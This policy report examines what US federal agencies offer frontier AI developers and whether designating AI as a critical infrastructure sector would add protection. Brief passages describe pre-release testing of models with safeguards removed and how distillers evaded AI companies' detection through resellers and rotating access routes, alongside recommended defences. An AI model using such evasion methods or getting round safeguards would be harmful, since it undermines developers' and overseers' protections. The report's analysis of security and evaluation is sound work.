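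The programs are for organizations with national security or emergency duties, including governments, critical infrastructure companies and some nonprofits. Eligibility depends more on the person's work than on the employer's general importance. A power company's control room manager has a strong case because repair crews need instructions during a blackout, but a researcher at the same company probably doesn't.

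For GETS and WPS, a company names a contact person, who sets up an account with CISA and requests access for particular employees. TSP takes more planning because a private company needs a federal agency to sponsor its request and has to explain what each line is for. If CISA approves, it assigns the line a priority code, which the company gives to its carrier. The company should register its lines before an outage, since a carrier can't prioritize repairs to an unregistered line.

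"Priority" has a more concrete meaning in communications than in incident response. A GETS call gets priority as soon as the user enters a valid code, and a carrier can look up which broken line has the higher rating. CISA doesn't have to judge how serious each emergency is first.

If critical services depend on a frontier AI developer's models, the developer could make a reasonable case for priority service for a few people and lines. For example, the engineers who restore service to hospitals might need to reach a data center when mobile networks are overloaded, and the data center might need its main network cable repaired quickly. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector could make it easier to find a sponsor for the cable. The developer would still have to show why each person or line mattered in an emergency, and would have little reason to register lines used only for research.

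## What frontier AI developers already receive

Frontier AI developers already work with several federal agencies, although AI is not a designated critical infrastructure sector. In most of the publicly known relationships, developers help the government, either by letting officials test unreleased models or by supplying models that agencies use for their own work. There is much less evidence that agencies help developers protect their models, staff and research. Officials and journalists call both kinds of arrangement "partnerships", which can make developers look better protected than they are.

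The table shows who mainly benefits from each relationship and how good the evidence for it is. "Documented" means the government or a company has announced the relationship, "reported" means journalists have described it, "inferred" means other facts make it likely, and "not found" means there was no public sign of it by December 2026.

| Relationship | Who mainly gets help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
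| Testing agreements with the Commerce Department | Government | Documented |
| Early access to models under the June 2026 executive order | Government | Order documented; participation not found |
| NSA use of Anthropic's Mythos model | Government | Reported |
| CISA's playbook for sharing information about AI incidents | Both | Playbook documented; use by developers not found |
| NSA threat information for selected developers | Developers | Plan reported; recipients not found |
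| September 2026 warning about Chinese companies copying US models' abilities | Developers | Documented |
| Security partnerships under a June 2026 presidential memorandum | Developers | Order documented; partnerships not found |
| Facility clearances through classified contracts | Both | Inferred |
| CISA site surveys, network scans and incident help | Developers | Not found |

Frontier AI developers may have received government help that doesn't appear in public records. CISA and the FBI rarely name the companies they help, and a developer has no reason to tell attackers which services it uses.

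### Testing unreleased models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, is the industry's main official contact for testing. It evaluates models for capabilities that might threaten national security, such as finding ways into computer networks. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

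Developers often give the center versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the model would do for someone who bypassed them. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, which houses the center.

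These evaluations can help a developer learn about a dangerous ability before customers do. But they measure what a model can do, so a model can pass all of them while stored on a badly protected server. Testing can also add a little risk, since it gives more people access to an unreleased model.

CAISI is also small. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that it lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). CAISI is unlikely to have people to spare for guarding the models when it already struggles to test them.

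### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), created another way for agencies to see models early. It is the order that also set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process, which works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold.
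2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

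For example, if a developer planned to give a group of banks early access on October 1, officials could start using the model on September 1. A public release might come much later. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or approval for new models.

The order contains little about protecting developers. Its opening section makes it US policy to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no program in the order does this for AI companies. Government access to a model must come with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those rules should make a leak from the government less likely, but they don't cover copies of the model on the developer's servers.

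The order also requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This would cover such a break-in at an AI developer, but prosecutors normally act after the theft and may be unable to reach a spy abroad. The order offers security tools to agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but AI developers are more likely to supply those tools than to receive them.

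Taking part might still bring a developer some protection indirectly. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Skadden, warns that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. It also advises developers to consider which staff will need security clearances for the classified tests. If agencies want those tests to happen, they have a reason to help clear the staff.

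It is unclear how much of this has started. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, describes White House meetings on August 3 and 4 to review the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The post is weak evidence, but the dates fit the order's deadline. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said later in August that his agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. The White House had told developers that the testing program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

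The White House had not published the framework by September 9, when a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, 2026). While the text stayed confidential, outsiders could not tell whether it promised developers any security help in return for early access.

### The September accord and the December statement

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

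Each company agreed to four layers of controls, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The companies are responsible for all four layers, and the commitments include no government help against spies or thieves.

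The accord concerns whether models behave as intended, and it doesn't call for auditors to look for theft. Its controls might still improve security as a side effect. For instance, an auditor who examined how a company monitors its models could notice that nobody was watching who copied them. But the depth of each review will depend on the company and the auditor it hires, because the accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

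The government's December 2 statement also grew out of help from AI developers, who had told officials about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies still called for faster upgrades because criminals and foreign governments will eventually have similar models.

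In the statement, the administration says it is working much more closely with companies in critical sectors and making sure infrastructure providers have the information they need. Its list of sectors includes "technology", so an AI developer might get some of this attention. Developers would also benefit from the encryption upgrades like everyone else, because they depend on encryption to protect employee logins and files moving between data centers. The same day, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among eight companies that publicly supported a faster move to new encryption standards, The Blaze reported. The statement doesn't commit agencies to protecting any particular developer.

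### Threat information from CISA and the NSA

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 so that officials and companies could plan for and respond to attacks together. In January 2025, JCDC published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which drew on two exercises in 2024 and advice from about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries.

The playbook has checklists for reporting an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one. A developer that finds someone has tampered with its training data could use a checklist to send CISA the technical details. CISA could then compare them with other reports and warn companies that use the same data. Taking part is voluntary and doesn't depend on designation.

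The playbook provides for help in both directions, but it is a set of instructions and doesn't guarantee that anyone will analyze a report quickly. There is no public record of which AI developers have used it or what they received in return. CISA has since lost staff, so the service may also be more limited than originally intended.

The NSA, which set up an AI Security Center in 2023, has described more direct help. In September 2024 Kristina Walter, who then ran the agency's center for working with industry, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies". The NSA would tell them what it knew about foreign governments targeting or misusing AI, so that they could disrupt the activity. Walter would not name the companies, but said they were selected for having the biggest impact on national security. A small developer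 therefore couldn't count on an invitation.

Another NSA official gave an example of what such a partnership can do. The agency knew that hackers were targeting a particular capability offered by a partner company. It bought one of the devices for its experts to examine and worked with four industry partners to address the weakness. A developer whose data centers used a vulnerable device could benefit a great deal from similar work. However, the official's example concerned critical infrastructure, and there is no public account of the NSA doing this for an AI developer.

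The center changed its name after Trump told agencies in September 2026 to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes security as protecting training data and models from attack, theft and damage, which is what a developer needs. But the center's stated mission covers national security systems and defense contractors. A model that a company sells only to the public, or is still developing, falls outside that mission unless the NSA reads it broadly.

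### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which for a time made it US policy to protect the AI industry's intellectual property from foreign intelligence threats and, when necessary, to give companies appropriate help. It directed intelligence officials to identify weak points in the AI supply chain and to review their priorities so they could better detect foreign intelligence threats to the industry.

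That instruction is no longer in force. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded the associated guidance. Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly, but it also has a passage on protecting developers.

The passage gave the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

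- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which specialists attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- security research that companies can't do alone
- stronger physical and cyber security at data centers
- technical support similar to what defense contractors receive

This is the closest thing the government has to a protection program for frontier AI developers, and it doesn't depend on designation. Some items on the list would fill gaps in the existing services. For example, help with vetting could be valuable because the clearance program doesn't let a company vet its own researchers. The memorandum doesn't specify what an agency could tell an employer about an employee, or how it would treat the many researchers who aren't US citizens.

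The reference to defense contractors also matters because the NSA offers them free services that developers without defense ties cannot get. Under the memorandum, the NSA could give those developers similar support.

None of this is guaranteed, because the list describes what partnerships "may" include, the work depends on available money, and companies can't enforce the memorandum in court. The passage on partnerships also leaves out CISA and the FBI, so a developer could get advice from the NSA about a foreign intelligence service and still need to call the FBI about a suspicious approach to an employee.

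The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. As of December, none of the agencies appears to have announced a partnership under this passage. They may have signed agreements privately, which would be sensible for security work, but outsiders then couldn't judge who gets help or how much.

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for such help. Written after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, it cites experts who put Chinese AI only 7 to 10 months behind US AI. If they are right, one stolen model could close most of the gap.

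### The September warning about distillation

The clearest public example of agencies helping developers is the warning about distillation that the NSA, CISA and the FBI published on September 8, 2026. In distillation, one company sends huge numbers of questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. This lets it copy some of the original's abilities without access to the original's weights.

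NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from US models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The targets included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

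According to the advisory, the companies avoided detection by buying access through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. When a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. They also recommend that developers, cloud providers and resellers share information, because each may see nothing unusual when a campaign is spread across several of them.

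If a developer changes its answers to customers it suspects, an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse results without being told. Sharing findings with other developers has fewer drawbacks, and the agencies are well placed to help because they can compare activity across competing companies. They can also add intelligence about the people behind a campaign, which a developer can't get from its own records.

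The warning came nearly two years after the campaigns began, although agencies may have told individual developers earlier. Some of its dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The inconsistency doesn't undermine the general finding, but a developer should check the details against its own logs.

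The advisory also offers only advice, so the companies have to stop the copying themselves. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, urged them to take "immediate steps to safeguard their platforms", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The recommendations concern distillation, and most would do nothing to stop an employee or an intruder from copying the model weights.

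### Classified contracts and cleared staff

Some developers have access to classified information because the government buys their products. In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to a White House fact sheet that doesn't name the companies.

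Classified work normally requires facility and personnel clearances, so the developers on these networks probably have both, at least for the parts of the business involved. The table shows what this implies for six companies.

| Developer | Testing agreement with Commerce | Defense or intelligence work | Facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Documented | Documented; Pentagon work largely withdrawn in 2026 | Inferred for 2025; current status not found |
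| Google, including Google DeepMind | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| Meta | Not found | Offer of its open models documented | Not found |
| Microsoft | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| OpenAI | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| xAI | Documented | Documented | Inferred |

The government's own security protects a copy of a model on a classified network, but these clearances don't extend that protection to the developer's servers, where researchers work on its next model. A foreign intelligence service would probably want that next model more than the copy. The clearances do allow a few people at the developer to hear a classified warning, if an agency decides to give one.

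Developers have also brought in former officials. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until 2024, joined OpenAI's board that year, and Anthropic created an advisory council in 2025 that includes former senators and national security officials. They know whom to call in an emergency and what an agency is likely to need before it can act. But Walter said in 2024 that her NSA team had not dealt with Nakasone in his role on OpenAI's board, so appointing a former official doesn't prove that a developer has a channel to the agency.

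Security teams probably also include people who still hold clearances from earlier government jobs, but no developer appears to publish how many. That number would matter more than who sits on the board, because the security team would have to respond to a warning.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are another possible source of expertise. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to build AI models with industry. Some laboratories guard nuclear weapons secrets, so their staff could teach developers a lot about protecting research. But the money is for building models, and any security lessons would be incidental.

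### What companies asked for in 2025

Developers' requests to the government are evidence of what they lacked. In March 2025, several responded to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels for developers and intelligence agencies to exchange warnings, which it compared to the information-sharing centers of critical infrastructure sectors. It also asked for faster clearances for industry staff and new security standards for the computers that train and run AI models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government, including access to classified threat intelligence.

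These were lobbying documents, and a company may ask for more of something it already has. The NSA had been recruiting partners six months earlier, so some developers may already have been receiving occasional briefings. But Anthropic probably would not have asked for a regular channel if it had been satisfied with what it had.

The Action Plan, published that July, responded in general terms. It called on defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers on protection from hackers and insider threats. It also proposed the AI-ISAC, the information-sharing center that did not appear to have opened by December 2026. NSPM-11 went further the following year.

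| Request in 2025 | What had followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular channels for threat intelligence, including classified warnings | NSPM-11 allows agencies to share threat intelligence, and three agencies published the distillation warning. No regular classified channel found. |
| Faster clearances for industry staff | NSPM-11 allows help with vetting personnel. No faster route for AI developers found. |
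| Security standards for AI computing facilities | NSPM-11 orders baseline AI security practices for national security agencies. No equivalent for private AI facilities found. |
| Higher priority for intelligence on foreign AI | NSPM-11 orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize it. |

Officials have therefore accepted most of the requests in principle. They have most directly met the request on foreign AI, which mainly requires intelligence agencies to change what they collect. This could help developers if the agencies learn of a planned theft and someone passes on the warning. Requests that require an agency to spend staff time on a particular company have moved more slowly, at least in public.

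### The Anthropic dispute

Relationships that rest on contracts and goodwill can also end quickly. The Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic did not let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

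Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had applied the supply chain risk label under two different laws. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude to block military uses. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic was challenging that decision in mid-November.

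In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defense work. The appeals ruling doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude. Defense One reports that even within the Defense Department, the NSA obtained exceptions and was using Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, because of a separate export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

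The dispute was about what the government buys, so it is weaker evidence about protective services. A developer that loses its classified contracts could lose the justification for its facility clearance, and with it some access to classified warnings. It could also become ineligible for the NSA's services for defense contractors. But nothing public suggests that CISA or the FBI stopped warning Anthropic about threats. The advisory they issued in September, while the Washington case was still undecided, described Chinese attempts to copy Claude. Anthropic's chief executive signed the White House accord four days after the company lost the case.

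NSPM-11 makes another break of this kind more likely. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or significantly change an AI system the military depends on unless the government approves. A developer that insists on limits like Anthropic's could violate that policy.

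Agency heads can grant exceptions, and the memorandum mentions "threat intelligence sharing" as a possible reason. Its drafters evidently expected that ending a contract could cut off warnings as well as software. Each exception can last at most a year, and the agency must report it to the White House within 30 days. A developer in a dispute with the administration could therefore keep receiving intelligence about foreign spies, but only if an agency head was willing to defend the exception to the president's advisers.

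## What designation changes in practice

Election systems offer the best evidence of what designation does, because the federal government designated them as critical infrastructure in 2017 and auditors tracked the results. The space industry is a useful comparison because it asked for the same status and didn't get it.

### What DHS promised election officials

On January 6, 2017, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made election infrastructure a subsector of the government facilities sector. The subsector includes voter registration databases, voting machines, polling places and the systems that count and report results. He announced the decision hours after US intelligence agencies released a report accusing Russia's leaders of interfering in the 2016 election.

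The designation of election infrastructure mainly promised priority for cybersecurity help and a way to talk in private. Johnson (2017), in *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure*, said elections would now be a priority for the department's help "on a more formal and enduring basis". The Washington Times (2017) reported that officials could also have "full and frank discussions with key stakeholders".

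DHS gave elections some priority before the designation. In a draft of the designation memo, *Designation of Election Infrastructure as a Subsector*, Johnson (2019) wrote that election infrastructure "continues to be a priority", which suggests that he was formalizing an existing practice.

Many states were suspicious of the decision to designate election systems as critical infrastructure. NASS (2017), a statement from the National Association of Secretaries of State, most of whose members run elections, called it "legally and historically unprecedented". DHS replied that states would keep full responsibility for running elections, according to eWeek's *DHS Adds Elections Machines, Systems to Critical Infrastructure List*.

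### Election services before and after

Former DHS Secretary Jeh Johnson told a House committee in June 2017 that 33 states and 36 cities and counties had used DHS scanning tools or asked for its advice before the 2016 election. By late 2019, CISA was continuously scanning systems for 40 states and 161 local election offices, according to Route Fifty's *Can CISA deliver nationwide election security?* (2020). Scanning probably grew by more than these figures suggest, because the earlier ones include places that only asked for advice. Still, most states had sought help from DHS before the designation. Most of the growth was in local offices, and 161 was only about 2 percent of the country's local election jurisdictions.

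**Clearances.** DHS could already sponsor state officials for security clearances under the 2010 order that also covers company staff. After the designation, it offered to sponsor up to three election officials in each state, but the designation didn't speed up their background investigations. In February 2018, agencies used one-day read-ins to give state officials a classified briefing. The next month, more than a year after the designation, Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that only about 20 of roughly 150 officials had full clearances.

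The clearest change was the creation of two councils. Federal, state and local officials formed a government council for elections in October 2017, and voting machine makers and other companies formed an industry council in early 2018. The two could meet privately under the rules DHS then used for critical infrastructure sectors. Their chairs wrote the opening letter of CISA's *2020 Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2020), with DHS as the lead agency.

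**Information sharing.** A federally funded center for sharing threat information among election offices opened in 2018. GAO reported that the center's local membership grew from 1,384 in 2018 to 2,267 in November 2019. All 50 states had joined by then.

States didn't need the critical infrastructure designation to receive federal money for election security. Congress gave them $380 million in March 2018 and another $425 million in December 2019 under a 2002 law, through the Election Assistance Commission, which is separate from the Department of Homeland Security.

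The DHS web page *Election Security* lists scanning, assessments, threat hunting, incident response and training. Companies in other critical infrastructure sectors could ask for much the same services.

Limited staffing also restricted the services election offices could get. In November 2019, CISA had 24 cybersecurity advisors and 100 protective security advisors for all 16 sectors, elections included, according to HSToday. DHS OIG (2019), an audit by the department's inspector general, had recommended more resources, better services and more outreach. DHS OIG (2020) found that, nearly four years after the designation, limited staffing still restricted additional services and assessments. Duplicate data sharing and limits on CISA's authority to classify information added to the problem.

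Route Fifty reported that GAO auditors interviewed officials from eight states, and that those from seven were "very satisfied" with CISA's support. The sample is small, and the interviews can't show whether elections became harder to attack.

### How much the designation contributed

The designation's own effect is hard to isolate because it came shortly after foreign interference in the 2016 election and was soon followed by hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. The interference prompted the designation, but it also gave DHS a reason to offer states more help and gave states a reason to accept it. Some of the later growth in that help would probably have happened without the designation.

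According to GAO, the designation formally allowed DHS to prioritize help for election officials, but leadership mattered too. In August 2019, CISA's director named election security one of the agency's top five operational priorities. Most designated sectors weren't on that list, so designation alone can't explain why election security was.

The designation mattered most for the councils, because DHS organized its councils by sector and elections had not had a sector. It probably also helped with the clearances and the information-sharing center, since both became easier to organize once DHS had a formal role. It mattered less for state-level scanning, because most states had already contacted DHS. It was not needed for the grants, which required only an act of Congress.

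The support proved less lasting than Johnson had promised. In early 2025, CISA put election security staff on leave, began reviewing their work and stopped funding the elections information-sharing center, which then closed. DHS did this without first revoking the designation. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut CISA's election work further, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

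A frontier AI developer would probably gain less than election offices did. Many counties have no security staff, so a free scan or an adviser's visit can be the best help they get. A large AI company can buy most of these services itself and mainly needs intelligence about foreign spies. The closest equivalent for election offices was security clearances, which were among the slowest services to arrive.

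### The space industry without a designation

Space companies show how much an industry can get without being designated a critical infrastructure sector. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a research group that grew out of a congressional commission, recommended making space systems a sector. Other industries depend on satellites for navigation, precise time and communication, and foreign governments had already attacked satellites. But in 2024 the White House kept the existing 16 sectors. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate sector made little sense.

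By then the industry had its own information-sharing center, the Space ISAC, which companies founded in 2019. It has more than 120 members, according to its board chair's testimony to a House subcommittee (Visner, 2026). It has signed agreements with several US agencies and with authorities in allied countries. In 2023 it opened a watch center in Colorado that monitors threats to satellites. It once warned members about a satellite that had moved into a position where it blocked commercial satellites' signals.

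Members provide most of the money for the space industry's center, so it has been less exposed to federal budget decisions than the elections center, which lost its main funder in 2025. AI developers have the money to do the same, so they could follow this example more easily than election offices could.

Satellite communications companies belong to the communications sector, so they can ask CISA for help. A space company with a Defense Department contract can use the NSA's free services. CISA also formed a working group on space systems in 2021. There is no public count of the space companies that get site visits, scans or incident help, so we cannot tell whether they wait longer than companies in designated sectors.

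The space industry still lacks one agency with overall responsibility. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, testified alongside Visner that support for space companies is split among CISA, NASA, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and others. CISA deals with satellite communications companies but sees only a fraction of what happens in orbit. Montgomery wants Congress to make space the 17th critical infrastructure sector and put NASA in charge of it, without new regulatory powers.

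### Four routes for a frontier AI developer

The president would have to create a new AI sector, and a developer's benefits would depend on how he defined it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a broad sector that covers model developers, data centers, chip designers and manufacturers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes a narrower one for AI data centers. Under the narrower definition, a developer that rents its computing power might be left out even though the data center it rents from was included.

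Designating AI as a new sector could also impose duties on AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA's pending incident reporting rule to cover them, and wants Congress to support enforceable security standards. The SC Media opinion piece *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* also favors designation but warns against a "compliance ceiling", where companies might do only what a checklist requires.

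Most developers probably already fit the information technology sector. CISA's director could confirm this for a developer by giving it a seat on the sector's council under ANCHOR-CI. This route is quick because it doesn't need a presidential decision, but the developer would join a system that works poorly in places. Montgomery testified that data centers fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. A joint task force on the two sectors' supply chains expired in January 2026, and DHS had still not acted in April.

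**Listing as a systemically important entity.** CISA's director draws up this priority list under NSM-22. CISA was already mapping such organizations before Congress had passed a law requiring it, according to PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It*. CISA could therefore list a developer without a new sector or law.

Because the test is disruption, a developer whose models help run hospitals and banks could make a good case for designation. A research company with few customers probably couldn't, even if its unreleased model was the one a foreign government most wanted to steal.

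**Defense contractor status.** A Defense Department contract makes a developer eligible for the NSA's services and, if the work is classified, for sponsorship for a facility clearance. Contractors also take on duties, such as reporting many cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours. A developer can lose this status along with the contract, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

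A company can use more than one route. Google, for example, could belong to the information technology sector, appear on the priority list and hold defense contracts.

### Which services each route would change

The table starts with a US developer that has no defense contract and already fits the information technology sector. The last column assumes it then wins a contract that involves classified work. The labels mean:

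- **Already available:** the developer can ask for the service today, and the route would make little difference to its request.
- **Higher priority:** it can already ask, or could qualify on other grounds, and the route would probably strengthen its case.
- **Newly available:** the route would give it something it can't get now.
- **No change:** it doesn't clearly qualify now, and the route wouldn't help.

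| Service | New AI sector | Information technology sector | Systemically important entity | Defense contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser visits and site surveys | Higher priority | Already available | Higher priority | Already available |
| Vulnerability scanning | Already available | Already available | Already available | Already available |
| Penetration tests by CISA | Higher priority | Already available | Higher priority | Already available |
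| CyberSentry sensors | Higher priority | No change | Higher priority | No change |
| Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Clearances for security staff | Higher priority | Already available | Higher priority | Higher priority |
| Facility clearance | No change | No change | No change | Newly available |
| FBI briefings and victim notification | Already available | Already available | Higher priority | Already available |
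| NSA services for defense contractors | No change | No change | No change | Newly available |
| Legal protection for shared information | Already available | Already available | Already available | Already available |
| Seat on a council | Higher priority | Already available | Higher priority | Already available |
| Incident response from CISA | Already available | Already available | Higher priority | Already available |
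| Priority calls and circuit repairs | Higher priority | Already available | Higher priority | Higher priority |
| A lead agency for AI | Newly available | No change | No change | No change |

A new AI sector would add only one item, an agency responsible for AI. It would also strengthen the requests developers can already make for six others. For example, the agency could nominate a developer's security chief for a clearance or sponsor a data center's network cable for priority repair.

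Being on the priority list would help a developer get more services than creating a new sector would, including incident response, where CISA already favors victims that other industries rely on when it scores incidents. Either change would only partly help with CyberSentry, because a developer would still have to run industrial control systems to qualify.

The developer would need a defense contract to use programs that are otherwise closed to it, unless the NSA starts to offer similar support under the June 2026 presidential memorandum.

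The "higher priority" labels are predictions. For the priority list, they rest on NSM-22's instruction that agencies use the list when they allocate resources. For a new sector, they rest mostly on the election case and on former officials' accounts, since CISA doesn't publish a rule that puts companies in designated sectors first. Agencies could also ignore the new status if they had no staff available.

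### The case for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI companies protect their own networks but can't protect the wider system around them. A flaw in one widely used model could affect every company that builds on it, and an attack on a data center's power supply or network cables could stop its AI services. The group wants a single agency to look at all of these risks together.

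It expects a designation to bring seven things:

- a lead agency for AI
- a place for AI in the national risk management plan
- security standards for the industry
- meetings between AI companies and other sectors
- a list of systemically important AI companies
- intelligence assessments that agencies share with companies where the law allows
- coordinated use of emergency powers and financing to protect supply chains

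Designating AI as a sector would add a lead agency, but CISA can list important AI companies without a new sector. ANCHOR-CI already allows meetings across sectors, and the president has ordered intelligence agencies to give foreign AI higher priority. A lead agency might do more with each of these because it would be responsible for following up. Standards and supply chain measures could also be valuable, but they are different from the protective services in the table.

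The risk management plan is a weaker benefit, because a chapter on AI would do little for developers if the plan were long delayed. In 2024 DHS promised to publish the first one in 2025, but Montgomery testified in April 2026 that it had not done so. The older national plan was last completed in 2013. The newest public plan he could find for the communications sector was from 2015, although CISA had given GAO an updated one.

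The group also has to explain why officials should make AI a sector after declining to do so for space. It says that regulators already covered much of the space industry, while no comparable authority covers AI, and that AI faces unusual threats such as theft of model weights. Both arguments have some merit, but officials rejected a space sector because space was spread across so many other sectors, and the same is true of AI. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the group's report, told CyberScoop that AI will be "so prevalent across different infrastructure" that its lead agency needs authority to coordinate with every department. She was arguing for CISA as the lead agency, but a skeptical official could use the same point to argue against a separate sector.

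### Resources and the fight over a lead agency

Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, said designation marks an industry as part of a function that the population and economy depend on. As the table shows, most of the services that CyberScoop attributes to designation are already available to developers on request. The election case gives more support to the claim that designation affects priority, although DHS had begun prioritizing elections before it designated them.

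Hayden's warning about a fight over leadership may be more important. He had worked on earlier attempts to create a space sector and compared them to "trying to find an owner", because every agency has to agree on who is in charge. The Commerce Department tests AI models and the Treasury runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, so both have a claim to leadership. CISA's position is weaker than its formal role suggests, because the White House left it out of the AI task force, as Geller reported.

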